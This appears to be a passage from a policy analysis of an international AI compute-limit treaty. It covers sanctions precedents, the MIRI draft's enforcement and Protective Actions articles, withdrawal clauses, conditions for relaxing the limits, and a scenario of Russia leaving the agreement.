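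| Pakistan | Loans, AI services, the same terms as India | Loss of loans and Chinese support | It tested a bomb eight years after losing American aid over its nuclear programme |
| North Korea | Fuel, food, relief from sanctions | Loss of trade with China | It carried out five more nuclear tests after UN sanctions began in 2006 |

Sanctions often weaken because a government enforcing them comes to need something from the sanctioned state. The United States dropped most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001, when it wanted their help after the 9/11 attacks. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

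Inducements have sometimes delayed nuclear weapons programs. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. Persuading a hold-out to go eight years without a large training run would be very valuable to governments worried about AI, even if the hold-out never changed its aims.

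Pressure may also work better than the record suggests, because a government that expects sanctions may never start the project that would provoke them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, but both relied on the United States for protection and neither had a bomb yet. Of the five states in the table, only Israel depends on a single member of the coalition to a similar extent, and an American president who threatened to cut its aid would face strong opposition in Congress.

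### What the MIRI draft allows against non-members and cheats

The MIRI draft exists in two versions. One is by Scher and colleagues, and the other, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders. Article I of the second version reserves AI chips and chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence for treaty members. Article VI normally bars members from selling such chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Sales of those machines between members also require an assessment of whether the buyer might leave the treaty.

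Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Executive Council to investigate or order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

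These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's training limit in 28 hours, before its government had to acknowledge the complaint.

Article XII lets a member take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the rules by trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions can include hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

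Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think clear threats deter better and are harder to abuse. But they still leave a good deal to the attacker's judgement, since a member can act without the council's permission and the council reviews the action only afterwards. In their version, the American-Chinese council works by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it had attacked without good reason.

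*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council would decide most matters by majority, and no member would have a veto. It could therefore order an inspection in the United States, China or Russia against that government's wishes, which would make enforcement fairer but might stop all three from signing.

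That version also treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove what the developer intended. But it would let a member attack a state for repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model that people have used since early 2025 without catastrophe.

The promise not to retaliate does not bind a state that never accepted the treaty. For such states, the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Governments have been reluctant to extend that right to threats that are still developing. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, for example.

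### Whether members could use force against a nuclear-armed state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote the book, has argued most openly that states could use force to enforce the limits. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and critics accused him of wanting to use nuclear weapons or of encouraging individuals to commit violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he rejects both accusations. He wants states to threaten conventional force, under a law that everyone knows in advance, and to use it only when diplomacy has failed. He counts the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons among the great achievements since 1945.

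Yudkowsky's example is a North Korea that steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The other powers would tell it to shut the site down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, since its leaders probably know that would end badly for them, but he would accept the risk. He has applied the same reasoning to Russia, even if Russia were certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wants the powers to state the threat bluntly because wars have started when one side misread the other's warnings, as Hitler may have misread Britain's over Poland in 1939.

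This argument depends on comparing two disasters. Let q be the probability that the project would cause human extinction if nobody stopped it, s the probability that a strike would stop it, and r the probability that a strike would start a nuclear war. If extinction is k times as bad as that war, a strike does more good than harm when

q > r / (s × k)

Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and extinction is five times as bad as the war. (All these figures are invented.) The strike is then worth the risk if q is above 4%. If the chance of war were 50%, q would have to exceed 20%. Someone who considers extinction 100 times as bad as the war, because it would also end all future generations, would accept the 10% risk of war if q were above 0.2%.

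Yudkowsky puts q close to 100% for a project that would reach superintelligence, so a strike on one easily passes the test. The case for striking a site that has only just exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP is much weaker under the formula, because q for that project might be tiny. The draft would therefore permit force in cases where its supporters' best argument for force is weak.

Rendall and colleagues support part of the case. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, and that the real question is whether humans would stay in control at all. However, a government that mainly fears domination by a rival has less reason to take the risk, because it can wait if its deterrent will survive. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside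 networks, and that even swarms of tiny drones sent to jam its missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving it perhaps dozens of warheads.

Nuclear-armed states have so far not responded to limited attacks with nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025. India struck Pakistani bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers the following month. But none of these attacks targeted a project that the defender expected to decide its future. A government that believed superintelligence was within its reach might respond more violently.

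The precedents for striking a weapons programme are less encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither country had a bomb. North Korea, the only nuclear-armed state among their examples, received sanctions. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence has made it hard for states to impose their full political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. Governments that have seen how differently Iran and North Korea were treated have probably drawn the same conclusion.

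The Security Council is unlikely to help. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so Russia could veto such measures against its own data centers. Permanent members can also protect their allies. The United States has often vetoed resolutions against Israel, and China might do the same for Pakistan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that critics of using nuclear institutions as a model cite the enforcement problems of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These critics also say that there is no consensus on AI risk like the one on nuclear risk that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

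Without the council, members would have to threaten force on their own authority, and the target might not believe them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over human-level AI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one. That would weaken a treaty that relies on the threat of attack.

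Whether enforcement could work depends heavily on the state and the measure. Members could deny chips to any of the nine nuclear-armed states, seize smuggled hardware in transit and probably risk some hacking. An air strike on a single site in North Korea is conceivable, though South Korea and Japan would face the retaliation and would surely want a say. A threat to bomb data centers in Russia, China or the United States would be very hard to believe. If one of the two leading AI powers cheated, the others could do little except resume their own projects. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That seems right unless they install hardware that lets them switch off one another's chips.

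### Why states want a way out

Most arms control treaties let members leave. Finke surveyed these treaties and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty should end. They provide only for a member that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
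| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1985 and 1987 | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | Six months | Nobody |
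| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | United States, in 2019 and 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Nobody |

Governments want to be able to leave an AI agreement because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on most subjects. If they couldn't leave, a state that changed its mind would be more likely to cheat, and some states would never join. Under general treaty law, a state can normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if every member consents, the members meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

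Many of these treaties require a departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk, but the state decides for itself whether such events have happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over possible missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, although its only treaty partner was Russia. Notice periods can also provide little warning. When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice, because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

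Finke would give members of an AI agreement a notice period of four months, so that they could be free of its limit before a country outside the agreement could overtake them. Such a country might obtain enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begin to build a data center for them. Builders can finish a frontier data center in about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free at about the time the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short by past standards. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

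The timing works only if members notice the construction at once. If they took two months to find the site and argue about it, the outsider would have a two-month head start. The period would be too long if builders became faster, and needlessly short if members could keep chips away from outsiders. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

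The twelve-month withdrawal period in the MIRI draft is meant to protect the remaining members from the state that leaves. During that year, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. For members worried about withdrawals, Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

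A nuclear-armed state would probably find such terms hard to accept. A state that left because it feared a rival would have to give up its AI hardware just when it felt most threatened. Finke's shorter period would be easier to accept but would give the other states much less time to react.

### Deciding when to relax the limits

Some states might stay in the agreement if it included a lawful way to loosen it for everyone. Finke imagines raising the limit on training compute in steps, each after the members have met a condition. The condition should accurately show whether the danger has fallen, be easy to verify, be acceptable to governments that value their sovereignty and, preferably, resemble one used in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy highest, but the most accurate conditions are often the hardest to verify.

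Members could lift the limits when a council of experts decided that development had become safe, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter. They could wait for a long period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one, and years without incidents involving weak systems would be little evidence about strong ones. They could also wait until they had created a joint global AI project, but any state essential to the project could then prolong the limits by refusing to take part.

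Technical tests can mislead too. In one company's trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the members had made the first result their condition for relaxing the limit, they would have relaxed it too soon.

Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits, so Finke recommends keeping them in force for a fixed term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on ozone, whose members committed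 to research before agreeing binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. But Finke would impose the limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than damage to the ozone layer.

The fixed term would make the agreement easier to sign but also more likely to lapse. As the fifth year approached, companies that expected the limits to end could stockpile chips and lobby against an extension. If an extension needed everyone's consent, any one of the nine nuclear-armed states could end the limits by refusing. Finke proposes naming a smaller group of members whose consent would be enough, though the states left out would have another reason to complain about their status.

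Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement with no fixed end date. They want the limits to last until researchers have had years of success in solving problems of AI control. They think this could take decades and that five years may be too short. A government that doubts the danger would give up much more under an open-ended limit than under a five-year one. A compromise would keep the limits in force after five years unless a large majority of members, including the United States and China, voted to relax them.

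### Four months after a nuclear-armed state gives notice

Suppose Russia has joined an agreement that combines the MIRI draft's rules with Finke's four-month notice period. It announces that it will leave, accuses the United States of cheating and starts building a data center for chips it already owns, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Russia must still obey the rules during the four months before its withdrawal takes effect. Constructing the building does not break them, but the draft also requires Russia to surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves, which it evidently does not intend to do. Its breach becomes undeniable once it moves chips to the new site without permission.

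The other members have the most options in the first month after Russia gives notice that it will leave. Inspectors can still enter Russia's declared sites, so they can check every chip against the register and find out how many Russia could move. Members can demand an explanation within five days and stop deliveries of chips, memory and electrical equipment. They should also ask what Russia wants, since its notice may be a bid for concessions. The United States and China have to decide quickly whether to give notice themselves, because if they wait a month, Russia will be free of the limit a month before they are. If they do give notice, Russia may conclude that the agreement is finished whatever it does. They could reduce that risk by promising to cancel their notices if Russia cancels its own.

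By the second month it should be clearer whether Russia is bargaining. If it isn't, members can freeze assets, restrict trade and refuse visas. They can also appeal to the Security Council, but Russia will use its veto. China's choices matter most, because it is Russia's largest trading partner and the most likely source of spare parts. Members can also offer asylum to engineers at the site who are willing to describe it. If Russia has named a specific fear, such as American AI that could find its submarines, the United States could offer extra inspections to address it.

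In the third month Russia starts to install the chips. Members now have grounds for Protective Actions, and they can still shrink the project without killing anyone. They could seize parts on their way to Russia, or hack the systems that power and cool the building. Russia might retaliate with similar attacks on American and Chinese data centers. RAND's recommended measures for making AI systems more resilient would help, but most would take longer than a month, so governments would need to have started them before the crisis.

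In the fourth month the data center is nearly ready. Members could destroy it with conventional missiles before training begins, but Russian commanders could not tell what kind of warheads the missiles carried, and few governments would take that risk to prevent a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could prepare to resume their own training, but that would restart the race. Or they could raise the limit for everyone and keep the inspectors in place, so Russia could lawfully use part of its new site. That might save the agreement, but it would show other members that threatening to leave is rewarded.

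If the members do none of these things, Russia could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about three hours after its notice expires. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would take about four months longer to exceed it, which would give the other members twice as long to change Russia's mind.
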